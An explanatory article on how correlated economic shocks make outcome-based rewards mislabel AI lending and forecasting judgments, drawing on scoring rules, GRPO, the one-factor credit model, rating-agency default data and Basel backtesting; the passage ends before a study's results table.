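# Rewarding AI judgments by realized outcomes when correlated shocks dominate the outcomes

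## Outcome rewards, decision quality and common shocks

Developers can train an AI system that lends, forecasts or invests by rewarding it for judgments that turn out well. This method doesn't require anyone to mark each answer by hand, and it works where good judgment and good results usually go together. Results become a less reliable sign of good judgment when a single event, such as a recession, determines a large share of them at once.

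Suppose an AI loan officer approves a loan to a bakery with steady sales and little debt. Three months later a recession begins, customers stay away, and the bakery defaults. A second AI loan officer approves a loan to an applicant with no regular income and several missed payments. A boom begins, and the applicant finds work and repays the loan in full. A developer who looks only at repayment will rate the second approval higher.

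Each approval is a judgment, a decision or forecast made before anyone knows the result. A mark based on repayment is an outcome reward, meaning a training reward or score computed from what happened after the judgment. The developer would rather measure ex ante reasonableness, which is how good the judgment was given the information available at the time. In his Amstat News column *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), the statistician Mark Otto starts from a poker hand and names each combination of decision quality and outcome.

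| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good judgment** | Deserved win: a sound loan, and the borrower repays | Bad beat: a sound loan just before a recession |
| **Bad judgment** | Dumb luck: a reckless loan just before a boom | Just deserts: a reckless loan, and the borrower defaults |

Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because the reward arrives before anyone notices that the process was flawed. An outcome reward that puts the reckless loan above the sound one mislabels them, giving the worse judgment the better mark because of how things turned out. Decision analysts have long warned against this. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the psychologist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet." They hold that information which arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality.

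In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a study of fairness in automated lending, a simulated lender earns the interest if the borrower repays, loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults, and gets zero if it turns the applicant down. On a $10,000 loan at 8% interest, those rewards are +800, −10,000 and 0. Suppose the bakery had a 3% probability of default (PD), which is the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a stated period, usually a year. Approving it was worth 0.97 × 800 − 0.03 × 10,000 = +476 on average. If the second applicant's PD was 20%, that approval was worth −1,360 on average. The break-even PD is about 7.4%. But the loan officer who approved the bakery received −10,000, and the one who approved the second applicant received +800.

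### Chance that averages out and chance that does not

The outcome of one loan is weak evidence about the quality of the lending decision. Looking at more loans helps if chance affects each one separately, but it helps less if a common shock affects them all.

Idiosyncratic noise is chance that affects only one outcome, such as a fire in the bakery's kitchen or an owner's illness. If a lender makes 1,000 loans like the bakery's and idiosyncratic noise is the only source of chance, about 30 borrowers default, and rarely fewer than 19 or more than 41. Some borrowers' bad luck offsets others' good luck, so the average reward is close to its expected value of +476.

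A common shock is an event outside the decision maker's control that moves many outcomes in the same direction at once. Suppose the same borrowers default at a rate of 2% in ordinary years and 10% in a recession, and one year in eight is a recession year. The long-run PD is still 3%, but the expected reward in the recession year is −280 per loan, whether the lender made a thousand loans or a million. If reckless borrowers default at only 5% in a boom year, reckless lending earns +260 per loan. The mislabelling covers the whole portfolio, and the large sample makes it look well supported.

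Bank supervisors rely on the same distinction. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes a model in which, across many fairly small loans, the risks specific to each borrower tend to cancel out, and only the risks that hit many borrowers materially affect total losses.

The algebra is short. Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco (2015), in *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks*, write the return that household $i$ earns on a risky asset in period $t$ as

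$$u_{i,t} = \nu_t + \epsilon_{i,t}$$

where $\nu_t$ is the shock that every household shares and $\epsilon_{i,t}$ is the household's own. The average return over $n$ households in one period then has variance $\sigma_\nu^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2/n$, and only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. Say the shared part has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the individual part 30. A single return has a standard deviation of 31.6 points. The average of 100 returns from one year has 10.4, and the average of 10,000 has 10.0, so almost nothing is left to gain. Spread 100 returns over 25 independent years, four households in each, and the figure drops to 3.6. A hundred results from many years beat ten thousand from one.

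Hahn and colleagues conclude that data from a single period contain no information about the uncertainty that shared shocks create. In one of their simulations, an economist who ignores such shocks estimates people's risk aversion at five to six times its true value. An overseer who grades an AI on one year's loans is in much the same position.

Common shocks are not always harmful. Andrews (2005), in *Cross-Section Regression with Common Shocks*, found that the standard statistical tests remain valid in some circumstances, while in others the test statistics grow without limit even when there is no effect to find. In lending, whether a shock does harm depends roughly on whether the judgments being compared are equally exposed to it. If two lenders go through the same recession with equally vulnerable borrowers, both averages fall by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same.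 But approving a loan and refusing it are not equally exposed, since a refusal earns zero in any economy, and neither are a forecast of 2% and a forecast of 10%.

The shock can also be political. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of questions about US politics in 2025 that were asked in 2023, when the presidential election looked like a coin toss. The election result does much to determine the answers to all of them.

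Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes can teach a decision maker about probabilities, as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck teaches a player what is in it, but only over a sequence of similar decisions. A common shock makes that sequence effectively much shorter, because a thousand loans from one year provide only one observation of whether a recession occurs.

### Scoring a probability

A loan officer that reports a probability of default instead of a yes or no must be scored differently, because a single outcome can hardly show whether a probability was right. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, meaning that about 30% of the events given that forecast should not happen.

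Forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the bakery a 3% chance of default scores (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0009 if the bakery repays and (0.03 − 1)² = 0.9409 if it defaults.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, state the strict version: the true probabilities score at least as well on average as any other report, and no other report ties with them. To see why the Brier score qualifies, let $p$ be the real chance of default and $f$ the forecast. The expected score is

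$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The forecaster cannot affect the first term, and the second is zero only when $f = p$. The unsquared gap between forecast and outcome would not work as a score, because the best report for any event less likely than not would be 0%. A loan officer scored that way would learn to report no risk of default for every borrower who is more likely to repay than to default.

A proper scoring rule makes honest reports score best on average, where the average covers everything the forecaster could not know, including whether a recession would come. The borrowers in the earlier example default at 2% in ordinary years and 10% in a recession. If nobody could tell in advance which kind of year was coming, the right report is 3%. The table compares its expected Brier score with those of two other reports.

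| Reported PD | Ordinary year | Recession year | Average over seven ordinary years and one recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0964 | 0.0292 |
| 3% | 0.0197 | 0.0949 | 0.0291 |
| 10% | 0.0260 | 0.0900 | 0.0340 |

The right report has a slightly better average over the cycle than the others, but it never ranks first in any single year. The forecaster who ignores recessions beats it in ordinary years, and the forecaster who always expects a recession beats it in the recession year. More borrowers per year would only make these wrong rankings more consistent.

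### From the score to the training update

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use such scores to change a model. The model's policy is its current tendency to respond in particular ways to a given situation. During training, the model samples many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and each receives a reward. The training program then performs a policy update, adjusting the model's parameters to make well-rewarded responses more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely.

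Whether a rollout was well rewarded depends on what its reward is compared with. If every rollout earned between 90 and 100 points, an update that reinforced whatever scored above zero would reinforce them all. So the program subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, and learns only from the difference. Researchers call an estimate of this difference the advantage.

The difference still contains luck. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives the example of two people who each pick lottery numbers, one of whom wins a million dollars. Their picks had the same expected reward, and the draw determined who won. An ordinary update uses only the total reward of an attempt, which Pan and Schölkopf split into an average, a part caused by the agent's actions and a part caused by the environment's randomness.

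Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Earlier methods often trained a second model, of comparable size, to predict the baseline. In GRPO, the model instead answers the same question many times (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and the group's average reward is the baseline. The original method also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues show that this division can shift the probability the model learns to report, so they omit it when training event forecasters. Subtracting the average, by contrast, does not change the expected direction of the update.

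Suppose three rollouts on the same borrower report probabilities of default of 2%, 3% and 10%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the borrower repays, the advantages (reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation) are +0.0034, +0.0029 and −0.0062. If the borrower defaults, they are −0.0566, −0.0371 and +0.0938. One default therefore pushes the model towards 10% about fifteen times as hard as one repayment pushes it away. This asymmetry is appropriate over a whole economic cycle, because repayments far outnumber defaults. But in a recession year, when one borrower in ten defaults, the pushes towards 10% outweigh the pushes away from it, while in an ordinary year, when one in fifty defaults, they are weaker. The model's estimates therefore drift with the economy, and adding more borrowers from the same year to the batch does not prevent this.

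Comparing rollouts with one another does not fully remove the effect of a common shock. *FinSMART* (2026), which trains a model to read financial news for trading, samples eight answers per event and relies on their relative ranking because market rewards are so noisy. The comparison removes anything that adds the same amount to every reward in the group, but the realized outcome, which is the same for all rollouts on a question, also determines their order. After a crash, the most pessimistic reading of the news tends to rank highest, whether or not the news justified pessimism.

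Some models are already trained on realized outcomes. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting agent with GRPO and a Brier reward on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live system that generates about two thousand new questions a day and updates the model once the events resolve. In *Trade-R1*, a paper on stock selection, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) use returns in excess of a market index as a reward, and warn that positive returns "may stem from luck".

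There are two kinds of remedy. One is to adjust the outcome by estimating how much of it the common shock produced and removing that part from the reward before training. The other is to have a human or AI grader give the judgment an ex ante grade, which measures how reasonable it was given the information available at the time and ignores what happened next. Adjusting the outcome requires a good estimate of how the shock affected each judgment's outcome, which is hard when judgments differ in their exposure to it. Ex ante grading discards the evidence that outcomes provide about the quality of a judgment. Baron and Hershey note that a judge who does not know everything the decision maker knew can properly learn something from the result, and that results are most useful when the decision maker has a motive to deceive the judge about what it knew.

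## How one economic shock moves many loan outcomes

Corporate credit ratings give a long record of how far a common shock can move default rates. S&P Global Ratings grades companies by how likely they are to repay their debts, from AAA down to CCC/C. For each grade, it counts how many of the companies holding it on January 1 default by the end of the year. Among companies rated B, the second-lowest grade, 0.25% defaulted in 2007, 10.87% in 2009 and 0.86% in 2010.

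| Year | BB | B | CCC/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.91% | 11.34% | 45.45% |
| 2007 | 0.20% | 0.25% | 15.24% |
| 2009 | 0.76% | 10.87% | 49.46% |
| 2010 | 0.59% | 0.86% | 22.83% |
| 2021 | 0.00% | 0.52% | 10.96% |
| 2024 | 0.17% | 1.72% | 28.36% |
| Average, 1981–2024 | 0.56% | 2.93% | 26.12% |

The years since 2024 have been fairly calm. S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* reports that defaults across all ratings fell 19% in 2025, which takes the count from 145 in 2024 to about 117. S&P Global Ratings' *Credit Market Research* (2026) recorded 91 defaults in 2026 by autumn, down from 100 at the same point in 2025.

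The swing in defaults between 2007 and 2009 was too large for idiosyncratic noise to produce. The agency classes companies rated BB+ or lower as speculative grade, and its figures imply that there were about 2,250 of them at the start of 2009. If each had defaulted independently at the 44-year average rate of 3.9%, about 88 would have defaulted, and rarely fewer than 69 or more than 106. In fact, 223 defaulted, compared with 21 two years earlier from a group of about the same size.

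Some of the swing still comes from changes in which companies hold a B rating. The agency revises its ratings as companies weaken or recover, so a company that struggled through 2008 may have entered 2009 as a CCC. When many companies default, the group left for the next year is also healthier, because many of the weakest are gone. This probably explains part of the fall in 2010. The population has changed much more over longer periods. The default counts and rates imply that there were roughly 320 speculative-grade companies in 1981 and about 3,270 in 2024.

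The default rate also depends on what counts as a default. In 2024, 59% of defaults were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company gets its creditors to accept materially less than it promised them. A company can also default more than once, and S&P Global Ratings treats one that re-emerges from default as a new entity. Repeat defaulters made up half of all defaults in the first two months of 2026, according to S&P's *This Week In Credit* (2026). These factors change too slowly to multiply a default rate by 43 in two years and then cut it by 92% in one, but they do mean that the record doesn't cleanly measure the economy's effect on a fixed set of borrowers.

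### The one-factor model

A simple model shows what a shared shock alone would do to a fixed set of borrowers. Oldrich Vasicek worked out the version for loan portfolios in the 1980s, and the Basel Committee's capital rules for banks build on it. Each borrower $i$ has a financial condition $X_i$ at the end of the year, which combines the state of the economy $Z$ with the borrower's own luck $e_i$:

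$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i$$

$Z$ and every $e_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A positive $Z$ represents a good year. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each borrower's condition depends on the economy. The square roots keep the variance of $X_i$ at 1 and make $\rho$ the correlation between any two borrowers' conditions.

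A borrower defaults if $X_i$ falls below a threshold $c$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $x$, then setting $c = \Phi^{-1}(\text{PD})$ gives the right probability of default over all possible years. For a PD of 2%, $c$ is −2.05.

Now hold the economy fixed at some value of $Z$. The borrower defaults if

$$e_i < \frac{c - \sqrt{\rho}\,Z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

Only $e_i$ is still random, and it is independent from one borrower to the next. So each borrower now has the same, separate chance of default, and in a very large portfolio the share that defaults settles at that chance:

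$$\text{default rate given } Z = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{PD}) - \sqrt{\rho}\,Z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

More borrowers make the observed rate land closer to this number. They don't bring it closer to the PD.

Take two lenders. Lender A chooses borrowers with a true PD of 2%, lender B chooses borrowers with a true PD of 4%, and $\rho$ is 0.15, the value that the Basel formulas use for home mortgages. These are the default rates that very large portfolios would show:

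| State of the economy | Lender A (true PD 2%) | Lender B (true PD 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| $Z = -2$ (a year this bad or worse comes about once in 44) | 8.3% | 14.5% |
| $Z = -1$ | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| $Z = 0$ | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| $Z = +1$ | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| $Z = +2$ | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Suppose an overseer sees results for lender A, the careful one, from a year with $Z = -2$ and for lender B, the careless one, from a year with $Z = +1$. A's default rate is 8.3% and B's is 1.0%. With the earlier rewards of +$800 per repayment and −$10,000 per default, A's average reward is about −$93 per loan and B's is about +$690. Averaged over all years, though, A's loans are worth more, at +$584 each compared with +$368 for B's.

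The table also shows that both lenders' default rates are below their true PDs in a typical year. For Lender A, this happens in about two years out of three, because rare bad years contribute so much of the average. An AI that correctly reports 2% will therefore look too pessimistic in most years.

It doesn't take an extreme pair of years to reverse the ranking. If the two lenders' results come from different, independent years, A looks worse than B whenever

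$$Z_B - Z_A > \frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.04) - \Phi^{-1}(0.02)}{\sqrt{0.15}} \approx 0.78$$

The difference between two independent standard normal draws has a standard deviation of 1.41, so this happens 29% of the time. Extra loans can't lower that figure, but results from more years would slowly lower it.

The risk of mislabelling depends on how far apart the lenders' PDs are and on how strongly the economy affects whether their borrowers default. If lender B's true PD were 8%, the risk would fall to 12%, and if it were 3%, the risk would rise to 38%. The Basel formulas set $\rho$ at 0.04 for credit cards and at up to 0.24 for large companies. With the original PDs of 2% and 4%, the risk is 14% at the credit card value and 33% at the maximum for large companies.

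Within a single year, both lenders face the same $Z$, and the default rate given $Z$ rises with the PD. So with very large portfolios, the lender with the lower PD always has the lower default rate, as A does in every row of the table. With smaller portfolios, idiosyncratic noise can still reverse the order, though this error goes away as the number of loans grows. If each lender made 1,000 loans in a year with $Z = +1$, A would expect about four defaults and B about ten, and B would have fewer defaults than A roughly 3.5% of the time.

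### How well the model fits the record

The rating data allow a rough test of these predictions, with BB companies standing in for lender A and B companies for lender B. Their long-run default rates are 0.56% and 2.93%, a wider gap than in the example. With those rates and $\rho = 0.15$, the model predicts that BB will look worse than B in about 12% of comparisons between BB in one year and B in another.

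If the BB default rate from one year between 1981 and 2024 is paired with the B default rate from a different year, BB has the higher rate in 201 of the 1,892 possible pairs, or 11%. For instance, 2.91% of BB companies defaulted in 2001, more than ten times the rate for B companies in 2007. When both rates come from the same year, BB has the higher rate in only one of the 44 years, 1982, when the groups were much smaller.

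The model also roughly matches the size of the swings. It implies that the B default rate has a year-to-year standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points, and the actual figure is 3.2. This comparison is not an estimate of $\rho$, because the mix of companies has changed so much, but it suggests that 0.15 is a realistic value for the example and that a correlation of this size is enough to produce the swings in the record.

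A correlation of 0.15 produces a correlation of only about 0.02 between the defaults of any two of lender A's borrowers. The effect on the portfolio is still large because that small correlation holds between every pair of borrowers, and a portfolio of 1,000 loans has almost half a million pairs. If defaults were independent, A's yearly default rate on 1,000 loans would have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Because the borrowers share an economy, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points even for an infinitely large portfolio. Statistical tests of PD forecasts that treat each borrower as separate evidence go wrong for the same reason.

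The fit is worse in some individual years. The B default rate in 2001 corresponds to a $Z$ of about −2.0, which implies a BB default rate of 2.8%, very close to the actual 2.9%. For 2009, $Z$ is about −1.9 and the implied BB rate is 2.7%, but the actual rate was only 0.76%. So the 2009 shock affected weaker companies much more heavily than a single $Z$ with the same $\rho$ for every company can explain, although changes in the mix of companies may account for some of the gap.

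Default rates can also move differently across regions. In 2009 speculative-grade default rates were high everywhere, from 5.95% in emerging markets to 11.78% in the United States. But in 2002 the US rate fell from 10.53% to 7.24% while the rate in emerging markets rose from 6.57% to 17.26%. In 2024 rates rose in the United States and Europe and fell in emerging markets. Two lenders in different regions may therefore have faced different economic conditions in the same calendar year, so the guarantee that the order is always right within a year doesn't apply to them.

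It also fails when one lender's borrowers depend more on the economy than the other's. Suppose lender A, still with a true PD of 2%, lends mostly to builders and hotels and has a $\rho$ of 0.30. Lender B, with a true PD of 4%, lends to people with secure public-sector jobs and has a $\rho$ of 0.05. At $Z = -2$, A's default rate is 12.6% and B's is 9.1%. A's default rate exceeds B's in any year with $Z$ below about −1.5, or roughly one year in 16, so an overseer who grades the two in such a year ranks them in the wrong order.

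A bank could fairly prefer B's lending to A's, because A's losses arrive together and could sink the bank. That preference depends on how much the bank should fear a bad year, and it doesn't mean A's borrowers are more likely to default. Bank supervisors handle this concern separately. The Basel rules require banks to hold capital for a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. For the original lender A, with a $\rho$ of 0.15, the default rate in that year would be 17.6%.

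### Levels and rank order

If a shock changes all default rates but mostly preserves their order, an overseer can learn more from the order than from the rates themselves. S&P Global Ratings presents its ratings as a ranking of default risk and measures their success with the Gini ratio, which compares the ranking they achieved with a theoretically perfect one.

The ratio is based on every possible pair of one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't. It equals the number of pairs in which the defaulter had the worse rating, minus the number in which the defaulter had the better one, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 100%, random ratings score about 0%, and an exactly backwards ranking scores −100%.

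In a hypothetical group of ten borrowers ranked by risk, the riskiest and third riskiest default. Pairing each defaulter with each survivor gives 16 pairs, of which the ranking orders 15 correctly and one incorrectly. The Gini ratio is the difference divided by the total, 14/16, or 87.5%. If a recession instead causes the first, second, fourth and fifth riskiest to default, the ranking orders 22 of 24 pairs correctly, and the ratio is 20/24, or 83.3%. The default rate doubles from 20% to 40%, while the Gini ratio falls by only about four percentage points.

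The agency's actual results look much like this. Its one-year Gini ratio has a weighted average of 82.9% since 1981. The ratio's standard deviation is 5.3 percentage points, about a sixteenth of its typical value, whereas the standard deviation of the B default rate is larger than the long-run rate itself. The ratings can even do a better job of picking out who will default in a year with more defaults. The number of defaults nearly doubled from 2022 to 2023, yet S&P Global Ratings reported that the Gini ratio rose by 7.6 points to 90.7%.

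For an AI loan officer, this suggests comparing borrowers from the same year and rewarding the AI for ranking the riskier ones lower. But a ranking doesn't show how high the risk is. An AI that reports 0.2% for every borrower whose true PD is 2%, and 0.4% for those whose true PD is 4%, would still earn a good Gini ratio. A bank that used those figures to set interest rates would lose a lot of money, because the rate on a loan has to cover the actual chance of default.

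A high ratio can also come mainly from easy cases. Of the 130 companies rated at the start of 2024 that defaulted during the year, 97 were already rated CCC/C, a category in which more than one company in four defaults in an average year. Separating such companies from AAA ones takes little skill. A loan officer spends most of its effort on borrowers near the line between approval and refusal, and a ratio calculated over all borrowers provides little information about them. The ratio also falls as the horizon lengthens, averaging 75.1% over three years and 69.2% over seven, so it is less informative about long loans.

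The ratio is also noisy when few borrowers default. According to S&P Global Ratings, the standard deviation of the one-year ratio is 19.6 percentage points for financial companies and 5.8 for nonfinancial ones. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Financial Services Default And Rating Transition Study* (2025) reported that only eight financial companies defaulted in 2023 and eight in 2024. The 2023 defaulters included Silicon Valley Bank and its parent company, both rated in the BBB category at the start of the year. With so few defaults, two unexpected ones are enough to change the ratio a lot. A common shock therefore affects even this measure indirectly. In a boom, there may be too few defaults to rank anyone by, and in an unusual crisis, the shock may cause defaults among borrowers who had looked safe. In 2008, 14 investment-grade companies (those rated BBB− or higher) defaulted, more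 than in any other year on record.

### Bad luck or bad lending in the subprime crisis

The one-factor model holds each lender's PD fixed and changes only the economy. In a real crisis both can change, and a lender that made reckless loans has an incentive to blame the economy. The collapse of US subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit records) is a good test because lending standards loosened in the same years that house prices rose and then fell.

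Falling house prices directly cause defaults. A homeowner who loses a job can normally sell the house and repay the mortgage. But if the house is now worth less than the loan, selling it won't repay the full debt, and the owner may have to default. This applies to both sound and unsound loans.

Christopher Palmer's *An IV Hazard Model of Loan Default with an Application to Subprime Mortgage Cohorts* (2024) separates the effects of loose lending and falling house prices. It examines why subprime loans made in 2007 had three times the foreclosure rate of those made in 2003. Simply comparing defaults with local house prices would mislead, because foreclosures themselves push prices down. Palmer therefore used only the part of each area's price changes that could be predicted from how much its prices had swung in the decades before these loans were made. Loose lending mattered, but price declines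 unrelated to lending standards caused much of the increase. A 10% fall in house prices raised the default rate by 50%.

An earlier version of the work, *Why Did So Many Subprime Borrowers Default During the Crisis* (2015), found that changes in borrowers and loan terms explained about 30% of the difference in defaults between years, and house prices explained almost all of the rest. Palmer estimated that if 2006 borrowers had faced the same house prices as the average 2003 borrower, their annual default rate would have been 5.6% instead of 12%.

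In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (2011), Yuliya Demyanyk and Otto Van Hemert judged the lenders more harshly. They used individual loan records for about half of the US subprime mortgages made between 2001 and 2007. For each year's loans, they adjusted the rate of missed payments and foreclosures for differences in the borrowers, the loan terms and economic conditions, including house prices. The adjusted rate rose with each year's loans for six years in a row before the crisis. Fast-rising house prices between 2003 and 2005 had hidden this decline in loan quality, because borrowers in difficulty could sell or refinance.

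The two findings are compatible. Palmer attributes most of the gap between the early and late loans to house prices, while Demyanyk and Van Hemert show that lending was deteriorating even when the results looked fine. An overseer who blamed lenders for all their losses in 2007 and 2008 would have penalized them for a lot of bad luck, but attributing all the losses to the housing market would have excused the roughly 30% that came from the loans themselves. Outcome rewards would have done the most harm earlier, in 2004 and 2005, when each year's results appeared to confirm that looser lending was safe.

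The fall in house prices is outside any single lender's control, but lenders as a group can move the national housing market. Easy credit lets buyers bid prices up, and the later fall is then partly the lenders' own doing, which complicates calling it a shock. Similarly, if an AI system made loans for many banks at once, its own approvals could contribute to $Z$.

Palmer's 50% figure is a proportional effect, so a 10% fall in prices would raise the default rate from 2% to 3% for sound loans and from 8% to 12% for weak ones. In percentage points, the increase is four times as large for the weak loans. If an overseer allowed for the crash by subtracting the same number of points from every lender's default rate, the correction would be too large for the careful lender and too small for the careless one.

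## Testing forecasts when the outcomes are correlated

An overseer who suspects an AI of underestimating default probabilities has to decide how bad the results must be before they count against the AI. If 35 of 1,000 borrowers default after a forecast of 1%, the forecast may be wrong, or the year may just have been bad. A statistical test calculates how often results at least that bad would occur if the forecast were correct. That frequency depends on how much independent information the 1,000 loans contain.

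### How many independent cases a portfolio contains

Suppose the overseer averages $n$ scores, which could be Brier scores or simply a 1 for each default and a 0 for each repayment. Each score has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of scores has correlation $r$. The variance of their sum consists of $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so the average has variance

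$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

Independent scores would give $\sigma^2/n$. The factor in brackets is what survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ loans and $r = 0.05$, the design effect is about 51 and the effective sample size is about 20. The effective sample size can never exceed $1/r = 20$. The first 19 loans are worth 10 independent ones, and any number of additional loans adds at most 10 more.

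Spreading the loans over time greatly increases the effective sample size. If the same 1,000 loans come from 20 independent years, 50 from each, the formula applies within each year and the total effective sample size rises to about 290.

The $r$ in this formula is the correlation between outcomes, not the larger $\rho$ of the one-factor model. For lender A, with its original $\rho$ of 0.15, $r$ is about 0.024. A thousand of A's loans from one year provide about as much evidence as 40 independent loans, and a million provide as much as 41.

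Correlation can also shrink the effective sample of an AI benchmark. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of how well language models recommend industrial maintenance, has about 45 question variants for each underlying rule. A model that gets one variant right tends to get the others right too, with an average correlation of 0.90. The design effect is about 40, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 130 independent observations, too few to separate the top three models. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), even a correlation of 0.1 among 25 prompts per template cuts the effective sample to 29% of the nominal one.

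### Proper scores in a single bad year

A proper scoring rule remains proper when the scores are correlated, because the expected value of their average is still the average of their expected values. But one period's average can be far from its expected value.

Suppose an AI correctly reports a 2% chance of default for each of lender A's borrowers. Its expected Brier score is 0.0196. In a good year, when 0.4% of the borrowers default, its average score is about 0.004. In a year with $Z = -2$, when 8.3% default, it is about 0.080, four times the expected value.

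The Spiegelhalter test, described in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006), checks whether the observed Brier score differs from the score expected of correct forecasts by more than chance would explain. If all $n$ borrowers have the same PD $p$ and default independently, the average score has variance $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2/n$. For 1,000 of A's loans, the standard error is then 0.0042, so the bad year's score is about 14 standard errors too high. An overseer relying on this test would reject the forecast, even though it was exactly right and a year at least that bad occurs about once in 44 years.

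### The binomial test

Bank supervisors have worked on this problem longer than AI developers have, because they must check the probabilities of default (PDs) that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. Their basic tool is the binomial test, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) describes in detail.

The test takes a group of $n$ borrowers who all have the same forecast PD. It assumes that the forecast is correct and that the borrowers default independently, which makes the number of defaults follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. The supervisor picks a confidence level $q$, such as 99%, and finds the smallest number of defaults $k^*$ for which

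$$\sum_{i=k^*}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\,\text{PD}^{\,i}(1-\text{PD})^{n-i} \le 1-q$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k^*$ defaults or more. If the actual count reaches $k^*$, the supervisor rejects the forecast as too low. For large groups, the equivalent threshold for the default rate is approximately

$$\text{PD} + \Phi^{-1}(q)\sqrt{\frac{\text{PD}(1-\text{PD})}{n}}$$

With a PD of 1%, 1,000 borrowers and 99% confidence, the expected number of defaults is 10, and the test rejects the forecast if there are $k^* = 19$ or more. Tasche calculates that, if the forecast is correct, the chance of 19 or more defaults is 0.7% when defaults are independent and 11.1% when $\rho$ is just 0.05. At that correlation, the test would reject a correct forecast about once every nine years, instead of at most once in 100 years.

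A larger portfolio makes the problem worse. As $n$ grows, the threshold moves towards the PD, while the default rate settles at a level set by that year's economy. With enough borrowers, the test rejects a correct forecast in every year when the default rate is above the PD. For a PD of 5% and a $\rho$ of 0.05, that is about 43% of years.

The independence assumption is more reasonable if the forecast already reflects the state of the economy, because little else may connect one default with another. Tasche distinguishes default probabilities that banks update with figures such as growth and unemployment from those that average over a whole economic cycle. An AI that forecasts a year ahead can account for only the predictable part of a shock. If a recession arrives without warning, the forecast errors are still correlated.

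### Correcting for correlation between borrowers

The usual correction replaces the binomial distribution with the one that the one-factor model implies. The supervisor uses the binomial formula to calculate the chance of $k$ or more defaults in each possible state of the economy, averages these chances according to how likely each state is, and looks for the smallest $k$ that brings the average down to 1%. These are the critical values that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published for a PD of 1% and 99% confidence:

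| $\rho$ | 1,000 borrowers | 10,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 defaults (1.9%) | 125 defaults (1.3%) |
| 0.05 | 35 (3.5%) | 322 (3.2%) |
| 0.10 | 49 (4.9%) | 470 (4.7%) |
| 0.15 | 63 (6.3%) | 613 (6.1%) |
| 0.20 | 77 (7.7%) | 755 (7.6%) |

So the 35 defaults at the start of this section are overwhelming evidence against the forecast if defaults are independent, borderline evidence if $\rho$ is 0.05, and unremarkable if $\rho$ is 0.20. Increasing the number of borrowers tenfold would hardly narrow the corrected band.

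The choice of $\rho$ matters more than the size of the portfolio, and one year of data can't determine it. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, thought 0.05 appropriate for Germany and suggested leaving the choice to national supervisors. The paper's scheme gives a forecast a red light if the number of defaults passes a 99.9% threshold. For 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 1%, red starts at 21 defaults if they are independent, at about 50 if $\rho$ is 0.05 and at about 148 if it is 0.20. At 0.20 the choice of approximation also matters, since a second method gives a threshold of 118.

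### The European Banking Authority study

Defaults are also correlated across years, because a weak economy usually stays weak for a while. In April 2026 the European Banking Authority, the EU's bank regulator, published a staff paper that tries to correct for both kinds of correlation. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, start from the one-factor model but let each year's economy $y_t$ depend on the previous year's:

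$$y_t = \psi\,y_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the new shock in year $t$, and $\psi$ sets how much of last year's state carries over. The corrected test uses the distribution of default rates that $\rho$ and $\psi$ imply.

They checked the correction by simulation, with a million runs for each combination of settings. Every forecast in the simulations was correct, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected 5% of them. These are the actual rejection rates for a PD of 5%:

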